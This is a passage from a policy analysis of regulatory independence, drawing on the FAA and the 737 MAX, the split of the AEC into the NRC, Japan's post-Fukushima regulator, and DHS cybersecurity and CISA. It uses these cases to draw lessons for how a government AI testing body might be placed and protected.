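Missing information does not fully explain the FAA's decisions. After the first crash, the agency's own analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if it was not fixed. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to a runaway tail control but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

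### What the inquiries found

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote the committee's findings, but the inspector general, who works for neither party in Congress, found many of the same weaknesses.

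The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). In one case, FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cable, which debris from a burst engine could cut. Managers sided with Boeing, which objected to redesigning the aircraft so late. FAA employees also said in a survey that they thought management cared more about helping the industry reach its goals. Congress had deleted the word "promoting" long before these events.

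The committee also found that some Boeing engineers acting for the FAA had failed to tell the agency about safety problems. Undue pressure may have been one reason, since 39% of respondents to Boeing's own 2016 survey said they saw potential for it in their work.

The inspector general's second report, in February 2021, focused more on the FAA's capacity. It found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash, and that FAA guidance was poorly suited to new technology in old designs. Engineers in the FAA's Boeing office were struggling to do their own certification work while overseeing Boeing's. The FAA therefore needed more expertise to know which questions to ask, and managers who would support staff when the answers were unwelcome, neither of which a new mission statement could provide.

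### The 2020 law and delegation since then

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It kept delegation but changed how it works.

| Weakness in the MAX case | Main change in the 2020 law |
|---|---|
| Key FAA staff did not know how powerful MCAS had become | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command |
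| Boeing selected the engineers who acted for the FAA | The FAA must approve new ones individually and assign its own advisers to them |
| Company managers could put pressure on these engineers | The FAA can fine a company whose managers interfere with their work |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly | The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features |

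Boeing had reorganised its delegated engineers to protect them from interference. In February 2024, a review panel created by the law considered this an improvement, but warned that managers could still retaliate against the engineers through pay and layoff decisions.

By then the FAA had also taken back some work from Boeing. Since 2019 its own inspectors had issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 they began doing the same for the 787. In January 2024 a panel still blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. The aircraft was a few months old, so the FAA had issued its certificate directly, but the mistake was hidden behind a cabin wall, which limited what a final check could catch. The NTSB faulted Boeing for how it trained and supervised its workers, and the FAA for failing to act on repeated problems with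 Boeing's records of removed parts.

In 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June. That September, the agency proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the delegated engineers to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on schedule. Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and 787, in alternate weeks. It argued that its inspectors could then spend more time watching the production line. That argument is reasonable after the Alaska accident, but it depends on whether the inspectors actually move to the factory floor.

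### Testing the usual lesson

The FAA's duty to promote aviation did not prevent flying from becoming far safer before that duty ended in 1996. According to the Transportation Department's statistics bureau, American airlines had about 1.5 fatal accidents for every 100 million miles flown in 1960 and about 0.1 by the early 1990s.

These figures do not show that the duty was harmless, because air travel was becoming safer around the world under many regulators. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculates that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–1997. Better engines, navigation and training probably account for much of this decline, and a regulator responsible only for safety might have made flying even safer.

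The safety record after 1996 is just as hard to interpret. A joint FAA and industry safety group, which relied on companies to share information about their own mistakes, reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% in the decade to 2008. The same 1996 law that addressed the dual mandate helped by letting the FAA keep volunteered safety information confidential. Closeness to industry therefore improved safety in some ways but weakened the FAA's judgement in others.

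Individual decisions are more revealing than accident rates. In 1972, when the FAA had a duty to promote aviation, its chief spared McDonnell Douglas a binding order. Some four decades later, when the word "promoting" was no longer in the FAA's mandate, its managers accepted Boeing's objections over the rudder cable. Both manufacturers were large, had a lot of money at stake, and knew their products better than the FAA did. This suggests that the FAA's dependence on the manufacturers influenced these decisions more than the wording of the law did.

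A defender of the usual lesson could fairly reply that Congress never really removed the duty to promote aviation, since the word "encouraging" survived and the FAA kept the same structure. The episode shows how weak a change in wording can be, but not what would have happened if Congress had moved all support for the industry to another agency. Congress also continued to reward speed in certification. A law signed in October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, made full use of delegation one of the goals for judging the FAA's certification work.

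### The space office

The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation is a useful comparison because it kept its promotional duty after 1996. It licenses private rocket launches, and its governing law requires the Transportation Secretary to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, warned in 2006 that these roles could conflict but found no evidence that they had.

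By the summer of 2025 the office had overseen about 1,000 licensed launches and re-entries, with no deaths among the uninvolved public. That is a good record, but rockets fly too rarely for it to prove much. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero deaths in 1,000 operations is consistent with a fatal accident rate as high as one in about 330, which would be unacceptable for airlines.

One fatal accident casts doubt on the safety reviews done by the FAA's commercial space office. In October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, an experimental tourist spacecraft, broke up over California after its co-pilot unlocked a braking system too early. He was killed. The NTSB found that the company's analysis had not considered this kind of human error and that the FAA had failed to notice that the analysis didn't meet its rules. It partly blamed pressure to decide on permits within 120 days and a lack of direct contact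 between the FAA's technical staff and the company's. Congress has also barred the office from setting most safety rules for the people on board until 2028, to give the industry time to develop. The deadline and the ban constrain the office much more tightly than a general instruction to promote the industry would.

The host's mission statement is therefore a poor guide to how well AI testers would be protected. Removing a duty to promote the industry from the law would be easy, and staff could cite the new wording when managers overrule them. But the testers would still depend on developers for access to models and for much of the knowledge needed to test them. The NTSB's separation is a better precedent for protecting unwelcome findings, and some proposals for an AI body follow it. But NTSB investigators usually start after a public accident, with wreckage to examine, while pre-deployment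 testers have to ask the company for evidence.

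## Did splitting the Atomic Energy Commission improve nuclear regulation?

Congress left the FAA with the job of supporting aviation, but in 1974 it separated promotion from regulation in nuclear power. It abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had done both, and gave the regulatory work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Four years after the NRC opened, half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and investigators concluded that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's habits. Since 2024, Congress and President Trump have pushed the NRC to do more to help the industry grow.

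### One commission, three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of almost everything nuclear in the United States. The AEC made the country's bombs and ran its nuclear laboratories. Private companies could not use the technology, so there was no industry to regulate.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened civilian nuclear power to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010), published by the NRC, explains that officials' main motive was fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. The act required the AEC to encourage "widespread participation" in civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. The AEC, which already made nuclear weapons, now had to both build an industry and regulate it.

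The AEC's overseers rewarded it for building that industry. In 1956, impatient members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the AEC for Congress, proposed a bill to make the agency build six reactors itself. The bill narrowly failed. According to Walker and Wellock, AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since overseers could count finished reactors but not the accidents that regulation prevented.

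A dispute in 1956 showed the effect. A group of utilities wanted to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners then voted three to one to approve a conditional permit, and the AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report.

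In 1957 Congress established the advisory committee in law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing for every reactor. The Joint Committee's staff had also considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, the AEC separated its regulatory staff from the rest of the agency. It gave them their own director in 1961, who reported directly to the commissioners, and moved them to offices in another town in 1963.

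### What the researchers found about core cooling

The fuel in a reactor stays hot after shutdown because radioactive decay continues. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to pump in more water before the fuel melts. Until the mid-1960s the AEC counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity if emergency cooling failed. But utilities were ordering much bigger reactors, and in 1967 an AEC task force admitted that a molten core might break through the containment. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a real accident.

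The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho, known as LOFT, in which researchers would deliberately cause a loss of coolant. According to J. Samuel Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history sponsored by the NRC, the regulatory staff had their own director and offices, but the AEC's reactor development division, under Milton Shaw, controlled the money for this and other safety research. Shaw's main task was to develop the breeder, which the commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted above all. When budgets tightened, he moved money from the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors to the safety of breeders. Annual spending on water-cooled reactor safety fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

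Tight budgets were only one reason LOFT fell years behind. The contractor managed it badly, and the AEC had redesigned it in 1967 to test emergency cooling. Shaw also insisted on strict quality standards, which researchers thought unnecessary for a reactor they meant to damage. Reactor manufacturers said their designs were safe enough without major new research.

In late 1970, Idaho researchers ran four preliminary tests on an electrically heated core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected the emergency supply. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The result might not have applied to a real plant, which had a core 16 times as long and between two and four cooling loops. The model had only one loop, so the water had fewer routes to the core. But the researchers had not expected the failure,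 and it cast doubt on the calculations that the AEC used to judge emergency cooling.

Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the metal casing around the fuel might swell to more than double its size in an accident and block the flow of water. Industry tests had put the limit on swelling at 60%. Manufacturers said the casing would survive up to 2,700°F, but at Oak Ridge it became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

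Meanwhile, the AEC was running out of money to pay the people who could investigate. Stephen Hanauer, who led the regulatory staff's task force on the problem, learned that eight of the 12 researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho would lose their jobs within months without more money. Staff had taken apart the equipment from the failed tests to build a better version, but had no money to reassemble it. Hanauer asked where else they were in trouble without knowing it.

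The AEC kept the results from the public, and at first even from the Joint Committee. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and it wanted President Nixon's support for the breeder. The story reached the front page of the *Washington Post* in May 1971, and within weeks the AEC issued interim safety rules without waiting for Hanauer's final report. The rules limited the casing to 2,300°F in an accident. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted this limit would always keep the casing from becoming brittle.

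The interim rules did burden the industry somewhat. The AEC expected two reactors in Florida to lose 7 or 8% of their power. A federal appeals court later upheld the AEC's refusal to shut or slow down 20 plants, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). But the court was judging whether the AEC had acted arbitrarily, and that test is much easier to pass than showing that the cooling would work.

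### What the hearings revealed

In January 1972 the AEC opened a public hearing on the rules. The hearing took up 135 days over a year and a half. Ford and Kendall (1974), two of the AEC's leading critics, point out in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. The participants included the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. Ford and Kendall's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, gave the coalition technical advice.

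The hearings made public how much the AEC's own experts disagreed about the interim rules. Around the same time, *Science* reported allegations that Shaw's division had used water-reactor safety money to speed up the breeder, and had forbidden safety researchers to talk directly to the regulatory staff. If the second allegation was true, the AEC's internal separation had made matters worse by cutting regulators off from the people who had the evidence.

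The final rules lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F. In 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, also moved water-reactor safety research out of Shaw's division and sought much more money for the research. The AEC had therefore begun to fix this conflict of interest before Congress abolished it, so the split does not fully explain the improvement in safety research.

LOFT finally tested emergency cooling with a nuclear core in December 1978. Its experiments suggested that the final rules were more cautious than necessary. The researchers were right that the AEC lacked the evidence to be so confident, but the cooling systems worked better than the critics had feared.

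### Who got what in 1974

The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* criticized the AEC's "incompatible responsibilities". The NRC's *Our History* says that by 1974 many of the industry's supporters agreed with its critics that Congress should divide the agency. Critics wanted a regulator with no stake in nuclear power, while Nixon, facing an energy crisis after the Arab oil embargo, wanted an agency that would concentrate on licensing plants and presumably do it faster.

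President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the two new agencies opened the following January, according to *Atomic Fission*, a joint history by the NRC and the Energy Department (Wellock and Boyle 2025).

| | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Energy Research and Development Administration |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Licensing, inspection and safety rules | Weapons, reactor development and other energy research |
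| Staff from the AEC | About 1,970 | About 6,320 |
| National laboratories | None | The AEC's laboratories |
| Safety research | Its own budget for checking that reactors were safe | Research for developing reactors |

The energy agency became part of the new Energy Department in 1977, so the laboratories and most of the experts ended up in the department that promoted nuclear power. The NRC could choose its own research questions, but it had to pay the department's laboratories to study many of them. For example, the LOFT tests, which the NRC sponsored at an Energy Department site, produced a great deal of useful data. Control of the research budget seems to have mattered more than ownership of the equipment. This is encouraging for an AI testing body that has to borrow another department's computers, as long as it has its own money and can publish what it finds.

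Any of several legal and political changes in the 1970s could also have made regulation stricter without a new agency. In 1971 a court forced the AEC to take environmental reviews seriously, and the AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the agency to fight its political battles. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee, which had spent two decades pressing the AEC to move quickly.

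### Three Mile Island

The NRC (2014) credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 makes that hard to accept for the NRC's early years. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow to a trickle. The containment held, and very little radioactivity got out.

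For years the regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but a small leak and human error destroyed the core at Three Mile Island. Similar malfunctions had occurred elsewhere, including at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open in 1977, but the warning from Davis-Besse never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In its report that October, the commission called for fundamental changes in the NRC, above all in its attitudes. It found that an "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC's work and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. The NRC was preoccupied with licensing new plants and did too little to learn from those already running. The commission recommended replacing the five commissioners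 with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. Carter kept the commissioners but gave the chairman more power.

The Three Mile Island accident was an early test of the split, because the NRC had existed for only four years and its staff had come largely from the AEC. Wilson's theory of agency culture would predict that they would keep working in much the same way. But their incentives had not changed much either, since politicians and utilities still wanted licences.

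The Three Mile Island accident changed nuclear regulation more visibly than the split had. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It put at least two resident inspectors at each plant site, required better training for operators and opened an office to study malfunctions. The industry created its own institute to inspect plants and share lessons. No core at an American commercial reactor has melted since. The AEC might have found it harder to halt licensing for so long, which favours the split, but nobody can know how it would have responded to such an accident.

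The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, but it was also lenient with a plant owner in a more recent case. In 2001 its staff prepared to order the Davis-Besse plant to shut down so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the NRC then let the plant run into February 2002. Workers soon found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that managers had delayed the inspection largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

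### Did independence make the NRC too slow?

The nuclear industry's supporters make the opposite complaint. People blame the NRC for accidents but don't credit it for cheap electricity or plants that open on time. Its staff therefore have good reason to ask for another analysis, especially since the applicant pays for it.

Walker and Wellock compare two plants in New England. The owners of Yankee Rowe applied to the AEC for a construction permit in 1956 and had an operating licence by 1960. Seabrook's owners applied in 1973 and didn't get an operating licence until 1990. Yankee Rowe cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts, or $220 per kilowatt, and Seabrook cost more than $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, or at least $5,200 per kilowatt. Prices in general rose a little over fourfold between 1960 and 1990, so Seabrook cost about five times as much per kilowatt after adjusting for inflation.

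The NRC was responsible for only part of this. Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation of its beaches, protesters fought the plant for years, and its main owner went bankrupt. Costs had also begun to climb well before the split. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that they rose steeply for American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972, when the AEC was in charge. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) traced 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. The NRC may still have caused some of that increase, because a change in its rules can create a lot of extra work for engineers and supervisors.

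More recent cases are just as mixed. The company NuScale spent over $500 million preparing an application for its small reactor, and the NRC took about six years to review and certify the design. But in 2022 the NRC rejected an application from another company, Oklo, because the application did not include enough information about possible accidents. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia started up about seven years late, largely because builders began with an unfinished design and the main contractor went bankrupt.

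Congress and the industry had complained just as loudly about delays at the AEC, even though the agency had a duty to promote nuclear power. The NRC may well have been too cautious with small and unusual designs. But bigger plants, new environmental law and the response to Three Mile Island probably raised costs much more than the split did.

### Congress and the White House change course

Both parties in Congress eventually accepted the complaint about delay. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would be efficient and not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. The NRC now says it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The chair of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) said the new statement was already "paying dividends", but warned against creating regulatory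 uncertainty.

This is milder than the AEC's old duty, since the NRC does not fund or develop reactors. Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, went further. It required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power, and to reorganise with fewer staff in some areas. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes it as an order to refocus the agency on encouraging new nuclear power.

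The next month Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without stating a cause. Whether presidents may dismiss members of independent agencies this way is in legal dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Regulator Grilled Over Independence After Trump Firing* (2025) reports that Democratic senators questioned the chairman, David Wright, about the agency's independence when he sought another term. A committee approved him 10 to 9, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Every Democrat voted no, including one who supported Wright personally but feared a "hostile takeover" by the Energy Department.

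That fear arose partly because the Energy Department had begun to approve private companies' test reactors. A second order in May 2025 told the department to set up a pilot programme and aim to have three such reactors running by 4 July 2026. An agency that promotes nuclear power was therefore again judging the safety of reactors it wanted built. Wright told senators that someone at a meeting had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy and Defense departments had approved. According to E&E News' *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*, he said he had replied that the NRC would not put its name on anything it had not reviewed and found safe.

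Under a rule of October 2026, companies may support an application for a commercial licence with test data and analyses from the two departments' demonstration programmes. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), based on the agency's announcement, says that applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards. This is reasonable in principle, because running a real reactor produces good evidence, but the NRC will need enough experts to notice when that evidence does not apply to the new plant.

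The NRC has been losing staff quickly. Legis1, which covers Congress, reports from a 2026 budget hearing that 510 employees had left in 16 months, nearly twice the usual rate, and that the agency had hired only 59 replacements. Wright, by then no longer chairman, said that commissioners chose their words carefully "for fear of being fired". His colleagues were more optimistic about morale, but a commissioner has little to gain from saying publicly that commissioners fear being fired if it is untrue.

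The NRC is nevertheless rewriting many of its rules at once. In the summer of 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026) thought it might be the agency's most important in a generation (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October the NRC set a target of about a year for most contested hearings and six months for the simplest. The hearings will start while staff are still reviewing the application (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The NRC's new chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would help the "expansion of nuclear technologies in America".

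In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts the AEC had tried to hide in 1956. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and important safety issues. The committee's chairman supports the change, and the committee would still review a case like the 1956 breeder. But the core cooling problem arose in larger versions of a familiar type of reactor, and the committee was the first to press the AEC to investigate it. The narrower role might make a future problem of that kind easier to miss.

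In December 2026 the NRC was still a separate agency with its own power to refuse a licence, but its commissioners had deadlines from the White House and good reason to worry about their jobs. It is too early to look for the effect of this pressure in accident statistics, because serious reactor accidents are so rare.

### Japan's regulator before and after Fukushima

Japan kept its nuclear regulator with the industry's promoters for much longer than the United States did. From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulation and promotion. A separate commission in the Cabinet Office could check NISA's work but had little power over utilities.

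In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. A parliamentary inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident "manmade" in its 2012 report. NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could knock out all its power, but NISA had not made TEPCO fix the problem. The inquiry described this as regulatory capture. TEPCO knew more than the regulators did and used that advantage to delay or weaken new rules.

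After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for fires and explosions that could disable their normal cooling. The inquiry found that NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to Japanese utilities. It thought the measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them. This is a striking difference between the two agencies, but the NRC was responding to terrorism, so it does not prove that a separate regulator is always more alert.

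In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The law restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. It also let the authority apply new safety standards to existing reactors, whereas NISA had often relied on utilities to make improvements voluntarily. This power probably mattered at least as much as the change of ministry. Utilities had to prepare for larger tsunamis and long power cuts before restarting their reactors. In 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

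The accident would have made any Japanese regulator stricter for a while. The public had turned against nuclear power, and courts were stopping some reactors from running. The inquiry had warned that new names and new people would not be enough.

The separation has since weakened in one respect. In 2023 Japan's parliament moved the rules on how long reactors may operate from the authority's law to one administered by the industry ministry, and allowed some reactors to run for more than 60 years. The authority still checks whether ageing reactors are safe. Its staff had discussed the change privately with ministry officials before the commissioners debated it in public. One of the five commissioners voted against the new rules, saying that no new scientific finding justified them.

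## How did cybersecurity fare inside Homeland Security?

When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which opened in 2003, it brought together several small cybersecurity units from departments with other main missions. The new department's own main mission was to prevent terrorism and control the borders. This reorganization had a different aim from the nuclear reforms in Japan and the United States, which moved regulators away from the industry's promoters. In 2018 Congress turned the cybersecurity part of DHS into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is a close parallel to an AI tester because it looks for weaknesses in other people's computer systems, usually with their consent, and can seldom make a company fix them.

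### The units that moved

The table shows how many full-time posts came with each unit, according to *Transfer of Budgetary Resources to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS)* (2004), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

| Unit | Former host | Main work | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Infrastructure Protection Center (NIPC) | FBI | Warning of attacks on computer networks and vital services | 307 |
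| National Communications System | Defense Department | Keeping official communications working in emergencies | 92 |
| Critical Infrastructure Assurance Office | Commerce Department | Planning with industries such as banking and power | 35 (50 according to Commerce) |
| Federal Computer Incident Response Center | General Services Administration | Helping civilian agencies deal with attacks | 25 |

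These 459 posts were about one in 400 of the posts that moved to DHS. Airport security alone accounted for more than 59,000. IT World Canada reported that merging the cyber units was meant to remove overlaps and close gaps in how the government handled information about security breaches.

The largest unit, the NIPC, had not done well inside the FBI. It was supposed to warn companies before an attack, but the FBI's main mission was to catch criminals afterwards. According to Nextgov's *NIPC cyberdefense vision blurred* (2001), the White House budget office thought the centre was meant to concentrate on law enforcement, "as indicated by its placement within the FBI", while other agencies disagreed about who should lead. InternetNews' *NIPC Gets Failing Grade in Warning of Hacker Attacks* reported GAO's finding that the NIPC had issued 81 warnings and similar notices since 1998, often when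 an attack was already well under way.

### The first two years

According to InternetNews' *Help Wanted*, DHS got at best half of the NIPC's staff, because the FBI kept at least a third of the computer crime analysts and others found new jobs in the bureau. Two days before the move, three of the top posts in infrastructure protection and intelligence were still empty (Krebs 2003, *White House Finds Homeland Security Jobs a Tough Sell*). One candidate, the former intelligence chief James Clapper, turned down the job of leading the new directorate. President Bush had just announced a separate centre for terrorist threats under the CIA, which made the job look smaller.

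DHS set up a National Cyber Security Division in June 2003, but its director did not arrive until mid-October. The DHS Office of Inspector General examined the division that winter and found that it had drafted three different structures for itself in four months (*Progress and Challenges in Securing the Nation's Cyberspace*, 2004). Branch chiefs were assigning work without direction from above, and the director began weekly meetings about priorities only in February 2004. By then the division had 21 employees and 63 contractors.

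GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2005) found that DHS had started work on all 13 of its main cybersecurity duties but had not fully met any of them. At least five senior officials had left within a year, including the director of the cybersecurity division. The division ranked so low in DHS that its officials could not make commitments to companies on the department's behalf. It took almost a year to answer some recommendations from industry, although staff had already drafted the replies. Hiring was so slow that one recruit withdrew after accepting a job. Some contractors had to work unpaid while waiting for DHS to renew their contracts, and one supplier stopped serving the division because of unpaid bills.

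State officials told GAO that DHS put cybersecurity second to physical security. Companies were reluctant to share information because they did not know who else in government would see it, and they often got little in return. When water companies asked about a possible terrorist threat, DHS told them to "watch the news".

Fully meeting all 13 duties was a lot to ask of a division less than two years old, since they included reducing weaknesses in computer systems across the country. DHS denied that its difficulties had prevented significant results. It had built a national alert system with more than 270,000 subscribers and a round-the-clock response centre. But GAO found that the division had the same trouble analysing threats that the NIPC had at the FBI four years earlier. In 2001, GAO had identified the lack of an accepted method for this kind of analysis as one of the problems, and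 a new host could not supply one.

### What the move cost

GAO counted posts, not people, so the loss of staff can only be estimated. If all 459 posts were filled before the move, and half of the NIPC's staff and everyone in the other units came, DHS would have received about 305 people and started with a third of the posts empty. If filling those 150 or so posts took a year, the government would have lost about 150 person-years of work. The loss could be higher, because at most half of the NIPC's staff came.

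The units moved into DHS on 1 March 2003, but the cyber division's director didn't start until seven and a half months later. Regular meetings about priorities began almost a year after the move, and more than 14 months after November 2002, when Bush signed the law and staff knew they would be moving. Even then, the units' old hosts were still providing services such as payroll and computer networks to DHS under at least 50 agreements.

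Moving a single AI testing centre would be much simpler than the largest federal reorganisation since the 1940s. But AI testers probably have better job offers elsewhere than the NIPC's analysts had, and several generations of models can appear in a year. A government should therefore choose the testers' leaders and set the terms of their transfer before it announces a date for the move.

### New duties without new budgets

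*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) gives the most detailed political explanation of DHS's problems. Bush at first opposed a new department, then proposed one far larger than anyone else had suggested. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast argue that he did so partly to avoid losing a major fight in Congress, but also that the merger served domestic aims that had little to do with security. Agencies moving to DHS got new security duties without a promise of extra money, so they had to take resources from their existing work, such as environmental regulation.

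The authors think the White House wanted to affect the agencies' other work, because its choices make little sense otherwise. It pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its own aides had warned that the merger could harm security. Legislators and agency staff said at the time that older duties would suffer. Bush also pledged that the new department would not cost more overall, and his aides were willing to consider including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration.

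The Coast Guard became the standard example. Cuéllar's *Running Aground* found that the Coast Guard spent fewer hours and less money on environmental protection inside DHS and took fewer regulatory actions. A bipartisan group of legislators had expected this and tried to keep the Coast Guard out, according to Cuéllar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*. But the Coast Guard had already begun to shift ships and crews to port security after the September 2001 attacks, while it was still in the Transportation Department, so some of the decline would have happened without DHS.

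The claim about motive is also hard to prove. Cohen and colleagues concede that only later historical evidence can show how far Bush and his advisers meant to weaken the older duties. The argument about effects doesn't depend on motive, because Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict neglect of the older duties whatever the overseers intended.

The authors argue that the merger hurt even duties plainly relevant to homeland security, such as cybersecurity. GAO's interviews suggest this was partly because "security" at DHS mostly meant protecting people and buildings from physical attack.

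### What the 2018 act changed

DHS was slow to raise the rank of its cybersecurity chief. In 2005 it announced an assistant secretary post for cybersecurity, but did not fill it until September 2006. Cybersecurity then became part of the National Protection and Programs Directorate, and companies and job applicants could learn almost nothing about the directorate's work from its name. The directorate later also guarded federal buildings and ran a fingerprint database.

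The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of November 2018 made four main changes:

- **Name.** The directorate became CISA, which its leaders thought would help with recruitment and with companies.
- **Rank.** CISA became an operating agency within DHS, like the Coast Guard. Its director reported directly to the secretary, but the under secretary who ran the old directorate had done so too.
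- **Tasks.** The fingerprint database moved to another part of DHS, and the guards followed in 2019, which left CISA with a narrower mission.
- **Structure.** Cybersecurity, the protection of infrastructure and emergency communications each got a division.

The act provided no new money and stated that it gave the department no new regulatory or enforcement powers. It also left the president free to dismiss the director at any time. CISA's strongest power came from an earlier law, passed in 2014, which let DHS issue binding security orders to civilian federal agencies. In 2021 Congress let CISA demand the names of internet customers whose equipment had a dangerous flaw, so that it could warn them. A 2022 law will require operators of vital services to report serious attacks, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for writing the detailed rules.

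### What CISA achieved without compulsion

CISA offers free scans and simulated attacks to companies, states and cities. Like an AI tester, it usually gives its findings to the system's owner and leaves the repairs to them. CISA reported that in 2023 it sent 1,754 warnings about devices with flaws that ransomware gangs were known to use. The owners of 852 of these devices, or 49%, repaired them, protected them in some other way or took them offline. Some would have acted without a warning, but this is still a useful result for an agency that could not penalise owners who didn't act.

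CISA's public list of flaws that attackers are already using allows a rough comparison between orders and advice. Since November 2021, civilian federal agencies have had to fix listed flaws by set deadlines, while for everyone else the list is only advice. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found in 2024 that federal agencies were much more likely than others to meet the deadlines. It also found that organisations typically fixed listed flaws in 174 days and other flaws in 621. That gap probably overstates the list's effect, because organisations have good reason to hurry when attackers are using a flaw.

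Election security may be the best example of CISA winning trust. Many state officials resented the federal government's offer of help in early 2017, but every state later joined a federally funded group that shared warnings about attacks on elections. CISA had no power over how states ran elections, which probably made it easier for them to accept its help.

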